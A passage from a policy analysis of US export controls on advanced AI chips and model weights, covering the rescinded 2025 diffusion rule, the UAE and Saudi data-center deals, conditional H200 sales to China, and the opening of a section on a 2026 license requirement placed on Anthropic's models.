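A developer could also avoid the control by keeping its weights in the United States. If it trained a model in Texas with ten times the threshold number of operations and sold access over the internet, it exported no weights and needed no license. BIS left such access unrestricted so that foreign customers could keep using American models. The developer also didn't need a license to share the weights with foreign engineers on its permanent staff, because BIS exempted employees of American and allied companies from the deemed-export rule for these weights.

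Counting operations had another weakness, because a developer that found a more efficient training method could make an equally capable model with fewer than 10^26 operations. BIS acknowledged that better measures might emerge and said it would consider them.

### What BIS would have learned

The table sorts the duties in both rules by the information they would have produced.

| Subject | October 2024 program | January 2025 rule |
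|---|---|---|
| Chip location | Site addresses; stock, delivery dates and recipients twice a year | Chip counts by facility twice a year; notice of new sites and cross-border moves; thefts and losses; for national holders, how they verify location |
| Customers | Current and potential customers at application; current customers twice a year | The same for national holders; no routine list from universal holders |
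| Security and ownership | Security, staffing and supply-chain plans; ownership; ties to restricted parties | The same, plus yearly outside certification and reports of Chinese investment and joint ventures |
| Training and models | Computing power needed for each use at application; actual use, in general terms, twice a year | Computing power needed for each use at application; usage logs if BIS asked; plans that a company disclosed when seeking permission |

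Very little falls in the last row because neither rule required a developer to announce a training run, hand over safety test results or report that a model had behaved dangerously. The 2024 reports on use came from the data center operator, which may know that a customer rented 20,000 chips for three months without knowing what the resulting model can do. Some cloud companies also develop models and would know what those models can do, but they had no duty to report it.

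A company with VEU status also needed BIS's permission to train a model above the threshold outside the United States and the 18 favored destinations, or to rent out chips for a company from elsewhere to do so. An application would have given BIS advance notice of a specific training run, the information a rival state would most want. But companies could avoid applying by training at home, which the rule encouraged.

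BIS also warned cloud providers about customers whose parent companies were outside the favored group. A provider that helped such a customer train a model above the threshold was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights. BIS would learn the answer only if someone applied for a license.

These gaps exist because BIS wanted to keep chips and weights away from China, and for that purpose a chip's location matters more than what it is computing. BIS wasn't trying to learn about AI development. A government that wanted to give Beijing notice of American training runs would have had to ask different questions, mostly of companies inside the United States.

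### The case for the rule and the objections to it

BIS argued that Chinese companies had evaded controls on China alone by buying chips through subsidiaries in countries without license requirements. A worldwide requirement would let BIS see where the chips went and who had them. BIS thought the case for controlling model weights was even stronger, because a thief who copied them once could send them anywhere. It also argued that slowing the spread of the most advanced models would give governments time to understand the risks of each generation. The White House added that the limits on location would keep frontier training in the United States.

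Industry disliked the rule. Nvidia, which had the most sales to lose, was the most prominent company to speak out against it, according to the research firm Kharon. BIS adopted much the same criticism when it announced that it would drop the rule. Its *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) called the requirements burdensome and said they would have stifled American innovation.

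BIS had expected complaints about the rule's burden and had exempted many transactions. Small orders and most sales to companies in the favored group needed no license, and BIS estimated that the whole rule would add about 800 filings, but that estimate covered only the paperwork. Rebuilding a data center to FedRAMP High standards and replacing Chinese networking equipment would have cost far more than the paperwork, and a cloud company with sites in 30 countries would have had to plan every expansion around the percentage limits on location. The complaint about burden seems fair, though it applies more to the security standards and location limits than to the reports.

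BIS also said in May 2025 that the rule had damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". BIS had reason to exaggerate because it was criticizing the previous administration, but the list of favored destinations supports its claim. The list included only 10 of the European Union's 27 members. Poland and Portugal, both NATO allies, had the same allocation as countries with no American security guarantee.

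Supporters could answer that an allocation of 50,000 chips wasn't a ban. Polish companies could apply for national status, American cloud companies could build in Poland under universal status, and the Polish government could offer assurances in return for a doubled allocation. These were real options, but each required Washington's approval, which an ally might reasonably resent having to seek. When the rule was published, its list of countries that had given assurances was still empty.

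A strict limit can also send buyers to other suppliers, as when France supplied fuel for India's Tarapur reactors. With AI chips, the size of this shift would have depended on the quality of the Chinese alternatives. BIS took these seriously enough to issue guidance on the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips on the same day it abandoned the rule. VEU holders would have had to stop relying on Chinese chips, but other buyers would not have had to, and might have turned to Huawei once their country's allocation ran out.

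### The decision not to enforce

The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Companies had until May 15 to comply with most of it and until January 2026 to meet the main security standards. Public comments were also due by May 15, so BIS would have begun enforcing the rule before it could respond to the last of them.

The export filing system already had new codes for shipments to universal and national validated end users, according to the notice *New BIS License Types C76*. BIS had also set up a public dashboard to show how much of its allocation each country had used.

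On May 13, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told BIS enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) noted that BIS also promised a formal notice of rescission and a replacement rule, but gave no date for either. The law firm Baker McKenzie pointed out that the text of the regulations would not change until the notice appeared.

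The January 2025 rule remained binding, although BIS had said in a press release that it would not enforce it. The rule had rewritten the reporting terms of the 2024 data-center program and shortened the list of required reports. It is unclear whether an operator approved in the summer of 2025 would still have had to describe how customers used its chips.

Because BIS never enforced the rule, there is no record of how companies behaved under it. Nobody knows whether cloud companies would have filed accurate chip counts, how many firms would have accepted the security standards to get a larger allocation, or whether BIS had the staff to check. No company had to decide whether to disclose confidential information to get chips. The industry's objections are weak evidence of what companies would have decided, because companies often complain about a rule before it takes effect and then comply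 with it.

The text is evidence of what officials thought they could demand. Government lawyers were willing to require detailed reports from foreign data centers and to control the weights of privately developed models under existing export law, though no court tested whether they were right. The text also shows that BIS dropped the questions about use when it revised its reporting list.

The rule's short life shows the risk of relying on such rules for promises to a rival state. BIS issued it without prior public comment, using an exemption in the Export Control Reform Act, and a new administration abandoned it four months later with a press release. If Washington had promised Beijing information that depended on the rule's reports, it would have lost its source before the first report was due.

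The announcement did not end the data-center program. According to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748*, the application requirements for data centers were still in the regulations in June 2026.

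## Assurances between governments: the Gulf data-center deals

BIS dropped the diffusion rule just before President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025. During the visit, American companies announced large data-center projects with partners in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. Buyers in both countries still needed licenses for American AI chips under older rules, so the administration could bargain with each country over how many chips it would get and on what terms.

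In such a bargain, an importing state can offer a government assurance about how buyers on its territory will use the chips. An assurance is enforced differently from a license condition. Suppose an operator in Abu Dhabi rents chips to a supplier of the Chinese military. BIS can revoke the operator's license if its terms forbid this. But if the UAE government has promised to prevent it, American officials have to complain to Emirati officials. The United States can hold back later shipments, but it depends on the UAE government to discipline the operator.

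A state can also promise things that no company can, such as stricter customs checks. The UAE made binding promises to Washington in 2009, when it signed a section 123 agreement to get American nuclear technology. Its AI deals are looser, and most of the specific promises that have become public came from companies.

### Microsoft and G42

G42 is an AI company backed by the Emirati state. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it, and the two companies signed an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement". Despite its name, the agreement is between the companies. The U.S. and Emirati governments only advised on the text, according to Microsoft (2024).

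Microsoft (2025) later said the agreement requires both companies to meet or exceed US standards for cybersecurity and physical security, export controls, data protection, responsible AI, and "know your customer" checks, which establish who is buying a service. Microsoft also consulted members of Congress from both parties and changed the draft in response. Its public accounts don't include the agreement's wording, the penalties for a breach or any duty to report to the US government.

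The agreement is a contract that gives each company a claim against the other. The US government's leverage over the project came from export licenses. Under the Biden administration, Microsoft obtained licenses that let it accumulate the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s in the UAE, in a mix of A100s, H100s and H200s. One of these licenses, for a site Microsoft would run itself, required it to keep certain personnel out of the building, according to Axios' *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal* (2024). Concerns that the technology would reach China had delayed that approval.

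The Biden administration also tried and failed to get a wider agreement from the UAE government. It had spent months helping to broker the deal between Microsoft and G42, according to Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). When Trump took office, the US government therefore had promises from the two companies but no general assurance from the UAE about AI chips.

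### The agreements of May 2025

The Trump administration reached an agreement with the UAE within four months of taking office. According to the US Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, the two governments would protect critical technologies "based on a set of joint commitments". The US would support a one-gigawatt data center in Abu Dhabi, the first part of a planned five-gigawatt campus, and the site would have to meet "robust US security standards". A joint working group would monitor progress. The department's announcement doesn't list the commitments or name the standards.

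The United States and the UAE agreed to make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, the UAE's ambassador, Al Otaiba (2025), described "dual investments" in the two countries. The UAE had pledged $1.4 trillion in all, and the Associated Press' *Microsoft to send Nvidia's top AI chips to the UAE* (2025) linked the country's access to chips to that pledge.

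In return, the UAE could expect up to 500,000 advanced chips a year. An earlier proposal had set the limit at 100,000, and some critics thought the US had conceded too much by raising it without asking for tighter security, according to Shilov in *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*.

Saudi Arabia's national AI company, Humain, was just as ambitious and spoke of obtaining 600,000 chips over three years. The Commerce Department has since also referred to an AI partnership agreement with the Saudi government, again without listing its terms.

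### Who got chips, and on what terms

American companies got the first licenses. In September 2025 the Commerce Department approved the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s for Microsoft, under what the company called "updated and stringent technology safeguards". Microsoft could ship far fewer chips than that, because it would use Nvidia's newer GB300s. An A100 has a TPP of about 5,000 and a GB300 about 60,000. If Microsoft converted by TPP, 60,400 A100s would equal roughly 5,000 GB300s.

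In early November, Microsoft expected to ship these chips to its own UAE data centers within months, according to The Standard's *Microsoft to invest over US15bln in UAE*. The company also said it would spend $15.2 billion in the UAE between 2023 and 2029. Because that money is going into the Gulf, it doesn't count toward the Emirati investment that Washington wanted.

In October 2025 the administration approved further exports to the UAE, but only for American companies such as Oracle, after the Emiratis agreed to reciprocal investments of undisclosed size. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* called this a setback for the UAE, which wanted to own AI infrastructure as well as host it. G42 was still negotiating with the Commerce Department and relying on its security measures to win approval.

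G42 and Humain got their licenses in November. The US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed each company to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s:

35,000 × 60,000 = 2.1 billion TPP

This was more than twice the 790 million TPP that the diffusion rule would have allotted to a whole country's ordinary license holders, but far less than the Gulf companies had hoped for. According to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), 35,000 of these chips would fill a data center of about 100 megawatts. At that rate, the Abu Dhabi campus would eventually need 1.75 million chips.

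The approvals depended on both companies meeting "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and BIS would monitor compliance. The department did not publish the requirements, and its statement indicates that BIS was still discussing them with the companies. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (January 2026) raised the idea of publicizing them as part of a clear roadmap for AI exports to the Gulf.

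### One duty, from the contract to Washington

The duty to screen remote customers matters most for keeping Chinese companies from using the chips, because a Chinese company can rent a chip in Abu Dhabi without moving it. Suppose that in spring 2026 the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese AI company asked to rent 2,000 chips from G42 for a month.

G42's agreement with Microsoft required G42 to identify its customers. Reuters (2024) described this rule as covering users of Microsoft's technology, so it may not have applied to chips that G42 had bought for itself.

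G42's export license was the next safeguard. According to Just Security, the licenses for the UAE limited remote access from China. The wording is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether a subsidiary in Singapore would have counted as Chinese, or whether using 2,000 chips for a month would have exceeded the limit.

G42 then had to apply these terms at the site. It runs licensed chips inside what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, which controls access, screens staff, logs activity continuously and keeps controlled equipment separate from everything else. G42 developed this system under the guidance of both governments. Presumably its staff would have checked who owned the Singapore company and either turned it away or given it an account and logged what it did.

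It is much less clear what information would have reached Washington. BIS has not disclosed how often G42 had to report or whether its reports named customers. In February 2026 G42 announced plans to build a "common operating picture" that would continuously show where the chips were, who controlled them and whether their use was authorized. It also planned to track use cryptographically, down to individual tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

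The sources disagree about how far this plan has progressed. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes a pilot that gives American partners a real-time view of the chips. But according to a State Department statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026), G42 and its partners were still "exploring" the idea in spring 2026. The State Department's account is more believable because G42 also describes the plan as something it intends to do, and the embassy's page is promotional.

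Jacob Helberg, the US Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, also called the common operating picture "a voluntary framework". If so, G42 could presumably switch it off without breaking a license. The system might also reveal less than its name suggests, because a count of tokens shows how much a customer is using the chips but not what the customer's model can do.

### The license requirement disappears

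On July 10, 2026, BIS stopped requiring licenses for AI chips going to approved buyers in the UAE. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) names three groups of buyers:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42
- eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

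Other buyers in the UAE still need a license or must ask BIS to add them to the list. BIS expected the change to save about 50 license applications a year, along with $950 in paperwork costs.

The change saved very little but had a large legal effect. Just Security concluded that the earlier security conditions and the limits on Chinese remote access ended along with the licenses. The new rule doesn't require approved buyers to file security plans, customer lists or reports on use.

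Its claim that G42 now has "near-unfettered" access to American AI technology is a little too strong. Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026) point out in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* that BIS's separate restrictions on dangerous end uses and end users still apply. An exporter must also ensure that every end user of the chips is on the approved list. But the rule doesn't mention customers who rent chips over a network, and BIS didn't address remote access in a general rule until November.

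G42's approval also expires on April 6, 2027. If G42 and Core42 have not become American companies by then, they will have to apply again. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. The deadline gives Washington some leverage again, but over G42's ownership. G42 could meet the deadline by selling shares, without telling BIS anything about its customers.

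Humain has no such privilege. No other country in the Middle East had the UAE's new status when the rule came out, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026). Humain's license conditions presumably still bind it, so the Saudi company now formally has firmer reporting duties than G42.

### Deliveries by late 2026

Few chips seem to have arrived under the November 2025 approvals. Humain received some in December 2025. The Emirati ambassador said in May 2026 that a first batch had reached the UAE and that more were on the way, but he gave no number.

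The first part of the Abu Dhabi campus was still unfinished in late October, when EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reported that 200 megawatts should start operating before the end of the year. This matches the ambassador's forecast from May 2025, though his embassy promises 500 megawatts in 2026 on its website.

The war with Iran has added to the delays. Iranian drones and missiles struck data centers in Bahrain and the UAE, and Amazon's servers in both countries went offline in early March and were still down in July. Just Security estimated that, even with fairly cautious assumptions about delays and insurance, a data center in the UAE would now probably earn less than one in the United States. In November, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) identified turmoil at Nvidia as another threat.

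No breach of the Gulf terms appears to have become public. This is weak evidence of compliance, because only a small number of chips had arrived before July and outsiders don't know the terms. If G42 had reported late or given an unauthorized customer access, BIS could have settled the matter privately.

### Attempts to extend the model

In July 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, suggested that Washington expand the UAE deal or replicate it elsewhere, and warned against new controls that would hold back American exporters, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Microsoft President Hopes US Builds on AI Chip Deal With UAE* (2025).

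The Commerce Department later drafted a rule that would have made one part of the Gulf bargain a general requirement by obliging foreign buyers of large numbers of advanced chips to invest in AI infrastructure in the United States. The rule would have effectively doubled the cost of a large AI cluster for companies in Asia, Europe and the Middle East, according to *US abandons controversial AI chip rule demanding foreign investment* (2026). The department abandoned the draft in March 2026. Observers then expected a replacement modeled on the Saudi and Emirati deals, but in July Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that BIS would not replace the diffusion rule, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

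G42 has proposed its monitoring plan as a blueprint for members of Pax Silica, a State Department initiative on the security of technology supply chains. The UAE joined in January 2026, and other members include Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The United States wasn't enforcing any license requirement for most chips bound for such close allies, so those countries had little reason to accept G42's level of monitoring.

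### What bargaining added

The argument for these deals is that a negotiator offering chips may be able to get a foreign government to change its policies, which a published rule can't do. Helberg told Congress in February 2026 that the UAE had taken "verifiable steps" to address American concerns about its ties to China. Asked about G42's Chinese ties, he said they had ended "to the best of his knowledge", according to MEXC. His department was promoting the partnership at the time, and in July Just Security still mentioned G42's reported ties to Huawei.

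There is better evidence that the prospect of a license changed how G42 ran its data centers. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company had spent more than two years building a record as a trusted partner, and the Regulated Technology Environment was ready before most of the chips. A common operating picture would also go further than the 2024 program for validated end users, which required reports only twice a year. G42 made these offers while it still needed the Commerce Department's approval, so they are a fair measure of what a motivated buyer will accept.

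The published terms of the 2024 program already covered security plans, customer lists and host-government assurances, so those conditions didn't require a secret negotiation. The clearest additions in the Gulf deals were Emirati investment in the United States and the promised change in G42's ownership, neither of which governs how anyone uses the chips.

The demand for investment may have weakened the security terms. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department reportedly approved sales only after pressing the UAE to honor its investment pledges, and Shilov reported that later rounds of licenses would depend on how those investments went. An official who found a violation at G42 would then have to consider how much investment a suspension might lose, and a buyer that understood this would worry less about being caught.

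Private interests add to the suspicion. Sheikh Tahnoon, the UAE's national security adviser, also chairs G42. According to Just Security, before the November approvals he spent half a billion dollars on a stake in a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. Democrats in Congress questioned Helberg about the purchase. The timing doesn't prove that the purchase influenced the approvals, but because the Commerce Department kept the license terms secret, it can't easily show that G42 met the same standards as anyone else.

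The Carnegie Endowment warned in May 2025 that country-by-country bargaining would end in either lopsided deals or a logjam, because the State and Commerce departments lacked the staff to negotiate so many agreements. Both happened to some degree with the UAE. Its chips were held up for most of a year, and then the administration lifted the license requirement without obtaining any visible new security commitment. The departments struggled with only two negotiations, whereas Carnegie had been worried about dozens at once.

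### What American developers had to disclose

American AI developers take part in these projects as operators, tenants and suppliers. Microsoft runs its own data centers in the UAE. OpenAI is the intended user of Stargate UAE, the one-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building, according to a G42 press release in AI Spectrum India's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*. Anthropic is a supplier because Microsoft uses its UAE chips to offer customers models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

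No published term requires any of them to tell the US government about a model. The closest is the "responsible AI" part of Microsoft's agreement with G42. It might include standards for testing models, but it binds only those two companies, and Microsoft has not mentioned any duty to send the results to the US government. In 2024 Smith spoke of a possible second phase in which Microsoft would export model weights to the UAE. The government could have asked about the models before allowing that, but Smith gave no timetable.

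The unpublished reporting requirements might go further, but they applied to G42 and Humain, and G42 would not normally know how the models of a tenant such as OpenAI had performed in safety tests.

In July 2026 the US government gave five developers of advanced models (OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI) license-free access to chips for their UAE operations on the same day. This was a good opportunity for BIS to make that access depend on advance notice of large training runs or on reports of serious incidents, but the rule requires neither.

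Developers that are not on the list, such as Anthropic, have to request the same access for data centers in the UAE, and BIS can still question them when they do. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. BIS has said only that it will weigh national security, foreign policy and the applicant's record of compliance, which leaves room to negotiate over disclosure. But a developer that found the questions too intrusive could rent chips in the UAE from Microsoft or Oracle, which already have approval.

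## Conditions on chips sold to China

Gulf governments helped their companies get American chips, but China's government has been much less willing to let the chips in, although Chinese AI companies want them badly. The US government first blocked sales to China, then offered to allow them in exchange for a share of the revenue, and in January 2026 published conditions for licensing them. By November it had approved the sale of far more chips than the Chinese government had let into the mainland.

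### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market. The chip has a TPP of about 2,400, half the main threshold of the 2023 rule, and Nvidia could at first sell it without a license. In April 2025 the US government notified Nvidia directly, without publishing a rule, that exports of the H20 to China now needed a license because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mainly for inventory it could no longer sell.

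In August 2025 President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from licensed chip sales in China. He said he had first asked for 20 percent. Nvidia told investors later that month that officials expected at least 15 percent but had not published any regulation requiring it. No publicly known condition required anyone to disclose information about users or models.

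The bargain produced almost no sales. On July 31 China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, but Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chips. Nvidia reported about $50 million in H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October 2025, 15 percent of which is about $7.5 million.

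On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that the US would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee, according to JD Supra. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, more than six times that of the H20. BIS's new rule took effect on January 15, 2026.

### What the January 2026 rule required

BIS had previously refused by default to license such chips for China. It now promised to consider each application on its merits if the chip's TPP was below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth, the speed at which it exchanges data with its memory, was below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS seems to have set the TPP limit just above that chip's.

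BIS requires the applicant, usually the chip's seller, to:

- show that the sale will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them
- keep total exports of the chip to China and Macau within 50 percent of what American customers have received, measured in TPP
- confirm that the chips are not for military or weapons use, and that no military user or company on the Entity List will get remote access
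- describe the buyer's physical security and the way it screens customers
- list the intended remote users who are in China or seven other places, or whose parent companies are
- have an independent American laboratory test samples from every shipment in the United States.

The volume limit covers each product from its launch to the date of the application. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers by then, it could send up to 500,000 to China and Macau. A new application a few months later could cover more, because American sales would have grown.

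Laboratory testing confirms that a chip is no more powerful than the seller claims, but it does not cover how the buyer uses the chip.

The requirement to list remote users is much broader. A Chinese cloud company would have to name practically every customer to which it planned to rent H200s, and the names would go to Nvidia and then to the US government. The company also has to promise not to transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone the license doesn't name without BIS's approval. Several Chinese developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Read literally, the promise would stop a cloud company from publishing the weights of a model it had trained on H200s, though BIS didn't discuss that case.

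This promise about weights is closer to a rule on a developer's conduct than anything in the published Gulf terms. But it applies only where the buyer or user rents out computing power, and it doesn't require anyone to report a training run or a safety test.

The applicant also gives all this information before the chips leave the United States. The rule doesn't require the buyer to report afterward on how it used them, although individual licenses may. BIS said it would routinely confirm that applicants' certifications are accurate, but visits to Chinese sites presumably still depend on the 2004 understanding on end-use visits.

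### Whether the government may take a share

Under the US Constitution, "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." Critics of the August 2025 arrangement argued that 15 percent of export revenue was such a tax. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbor charge on exports because exporters paid according to the value of their cargo, not the services they used. A share of revenue has the same defect. ECRA also forbids the government to charge a fee in connection with a license application.

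The administration had no developed answer in August 2025, when the White House said the Commerce Department was still working out the legal details. It would be a weak defense to call the payment voluntary on the grounds that nobody forced Nvidia to sell to China. Nvidia couldn't sell the chips without a license, and officials expected the payment in connection with that license.

For the H200, the administration collected the money as an import tariff instead. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan. Sellers bring them into the United States, pay the 25 percent tariff and then export them to China, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The Constitution allows taxes on imports, and section 232 of a 1962 trade law lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security.

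The January rule encourages sellers to use this route because BIS still presumes it will deny applications to send the chips to China from abroad (Covington 2026). Testing the chips in the United States also brings them to where the tariff applies.

Critics can reply that a tariff on chips imported only to be re-exported is in effect an export tax. It is also hard to see how importing chips bound for China threatens American security. The government's position is still much stronger than it was in 2025, because it now has a statute to cite and collects the money at the border. No court seems to have ruled on either arrangement. Nvidia and AMD would be the obvious plaintiffs, but suing could endanger the licenses they wanted.

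The objection is only about money, so a court could strike down the payment and leave a duty to report intact.

### What BIS approved

From December 2025 through May 2026, BIS approved exports of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that sellers had asked to ship. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) lists approvals of 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. If all 879,000 were H200s, they would total about 13.9 billion TPP, more than six times what the Commerce Department allowed either G42 or Humain in November 2025.

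All four of those companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies. That doesn't by itself breach the January rule, which relies on BIS's own definition of a military user and on the Entity List. But BIS stopped adding Chinese companies to the Entity List in October 2025, according to Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department also held off on listing the AI developer DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. This weakened the condition on customers without changing the rule's text, because a company that BIS hasn't listed may pass the screening.

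There are also doubts about how carefully BIS checked the buyers it approved. New Matrix, a Chinese company, had permission to assemble H200s into servers. *爭議＋1！紐時查訪組裝輝達H200中企美國廠發現竟是「空殼」* (彭, 2026) reports that New York Times reporters visited the company's registered office near Beijing and found an empty building whose managers had no record of it. The company's owner had links to an investment fund that the US blacklisted in 2024. Two analysts suspected that New Matrix was a front company, but nobody has proved it.

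A pre-license check should have revealed the empty office, but BIS may have been rushing. Three people told The Information that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made the approval figures public on November 19, 2026. ECRA requires the Commerce Department to give license information to the chairs and senior minority members of the relevant committees, according to the Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks. Kessler had sent Congress a confidential list by July. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) called the release the most detailed in the act's history.

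A company that gives BIS commercial information therefore can't be sure the information will stay secret, even if BIS wants to protect it. The sizes of Chinese buyers' orders appeared in the news, and an American developer could fear that its training plans would become public too.

### What Beijing let in

No chips had arrived by May, and on July 14 Kessler told Congress that "very few" had been shipped. Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had received their first H200s by late August.

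China's government controlled the pace of sales. In January, the White House adviser David Sacks said China was rejecting the H200, according to *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026). In July, Chinese officials reportedly told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of the chips for training AI models. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. The officials wanted companies to favor Chinese processors for inference, which means running finished models.

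By August China was issuing import licenses case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that most of the chips Washington had licensed for each company had to stay outside the mainland. In practice this meant keeping them in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

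About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November, according to two people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. If Tencent was one of them, it had received less than 7 percent of what BIS had approved for it by May.

Nvidia's sales figures don't fit this stockpile well. The company sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter ended October 25, 2026. Spread over 600,000 chips, that is $4,000 each, a small fraction of the price of an H200. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet counted many of the chips as sold, or the two people overstated the number. The tariff on the $2.4 billion in sales could have brought the US government up to $600 million.

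On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned as chief executive the week before.

### Willing companies and an unwilling government

A license condition works only if the buyer wants the goods more than it minds the disclosure. Chinese companies wanted the H200. By the end of October, sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200 chips, about three times the price a year earlier.

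The companies also seem to have accepted the conditions. The 3.4 million chips in the applications are weak evidence of this, because BIS let sellers apply first and supply the certification later, as long as it arrived before export. The chips that reached Hong Kong and the mainland under license are better evidence, because the buyer should have described its security and customer screening and named its remote users before each shipment. Nobody outside the government can tell how complete or truthful those answers were.

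Beijing objected mostly to depending on American technology, so its refusal doesn't show that it found the disclosures intolerable. The H20 dispute comes closer to showing that, because the Chinese regulator complained about location tracking that American lawmakers had only proposed. This suggests that Beijing would resist monitoring built into a chip more than a form the buyer fills in.

The buyers also had other options. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weaker and comply with the export rules. Their combined list price was more than $35 billion, over 14 times Nvidia's licensed sales in the August-to-October quarter. Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries, and BIS did not move to restrict this until November 2026. A company that can do much of its work on weaker or rented chips has less reason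 to give the US government its customer list.

### Whether conditional sales keep leverage or give it away

Supporters of the sales argue that Chinese developers who build on Nvidia's chips and software will keep needing an American supplier, so Washington could threaten to cut them off. A ban, they say, would push those developers toward Huawei and remove that leverage. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, Kessler said selling the H200 "under controlled conditions" would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reported that Huang called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", though his company had billions of dollars at stake.

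Opponents think China needs the chips themselves. Mast told a January hearing that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if it could buy Nvidia's chips freely, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026). After a classified briefing in April, he and the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee (2026) said export controls had strengthened the American advantage. Roll Call (2026) reported that Mast's committee voted 42 to 2 in January for a bill on licensing chip exports. Sacks endorsed a post that said the bill would weaken Trump's position against China, according to ArcaMax.

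Beijing's conduct supports part of the case for selling. Its officials must have seen dependence on Nvidia as a real danger, because they kept chips from companies that wanted them. But they responded to that danger by rationing imports and reserving inference for Chinese processors. Washington can't build leverage through dependence if Beijing anticipates this and limits purchases. The opponents' fear has hardly been tested either, because few of the approved chips reached the mainland.

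Meeks complained that Trump had turned export controls into a bargaining chip in wider negotiations with China. The delayed additions to the Entity List support his complaint. Once the sales became part of a trade truce, enforcing the controls could endanger it, so the arrangement also gave Beijing some leverage over Washington.

The United States could have used the bargain to ask Chinese developers for notice of large training runs or serious accidents, but the published conditions don't require either. Adding such requirements would be harder now that no further shipments are planned.

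## A license requirement placed on a developer's models: Anthropic in June 2026

In June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a license before letting any foreign person use its two newest AI models. Anthropic shut both down for everyone, and the department withdrew the requirement 18 days later, after the company made several commitments. The bargains over chips had mostly put duties on sellers and data centers, but this one put them on a developer. Some of those duties concerned what Anthropic would tell the US government about its models.

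### From release to withdrawal

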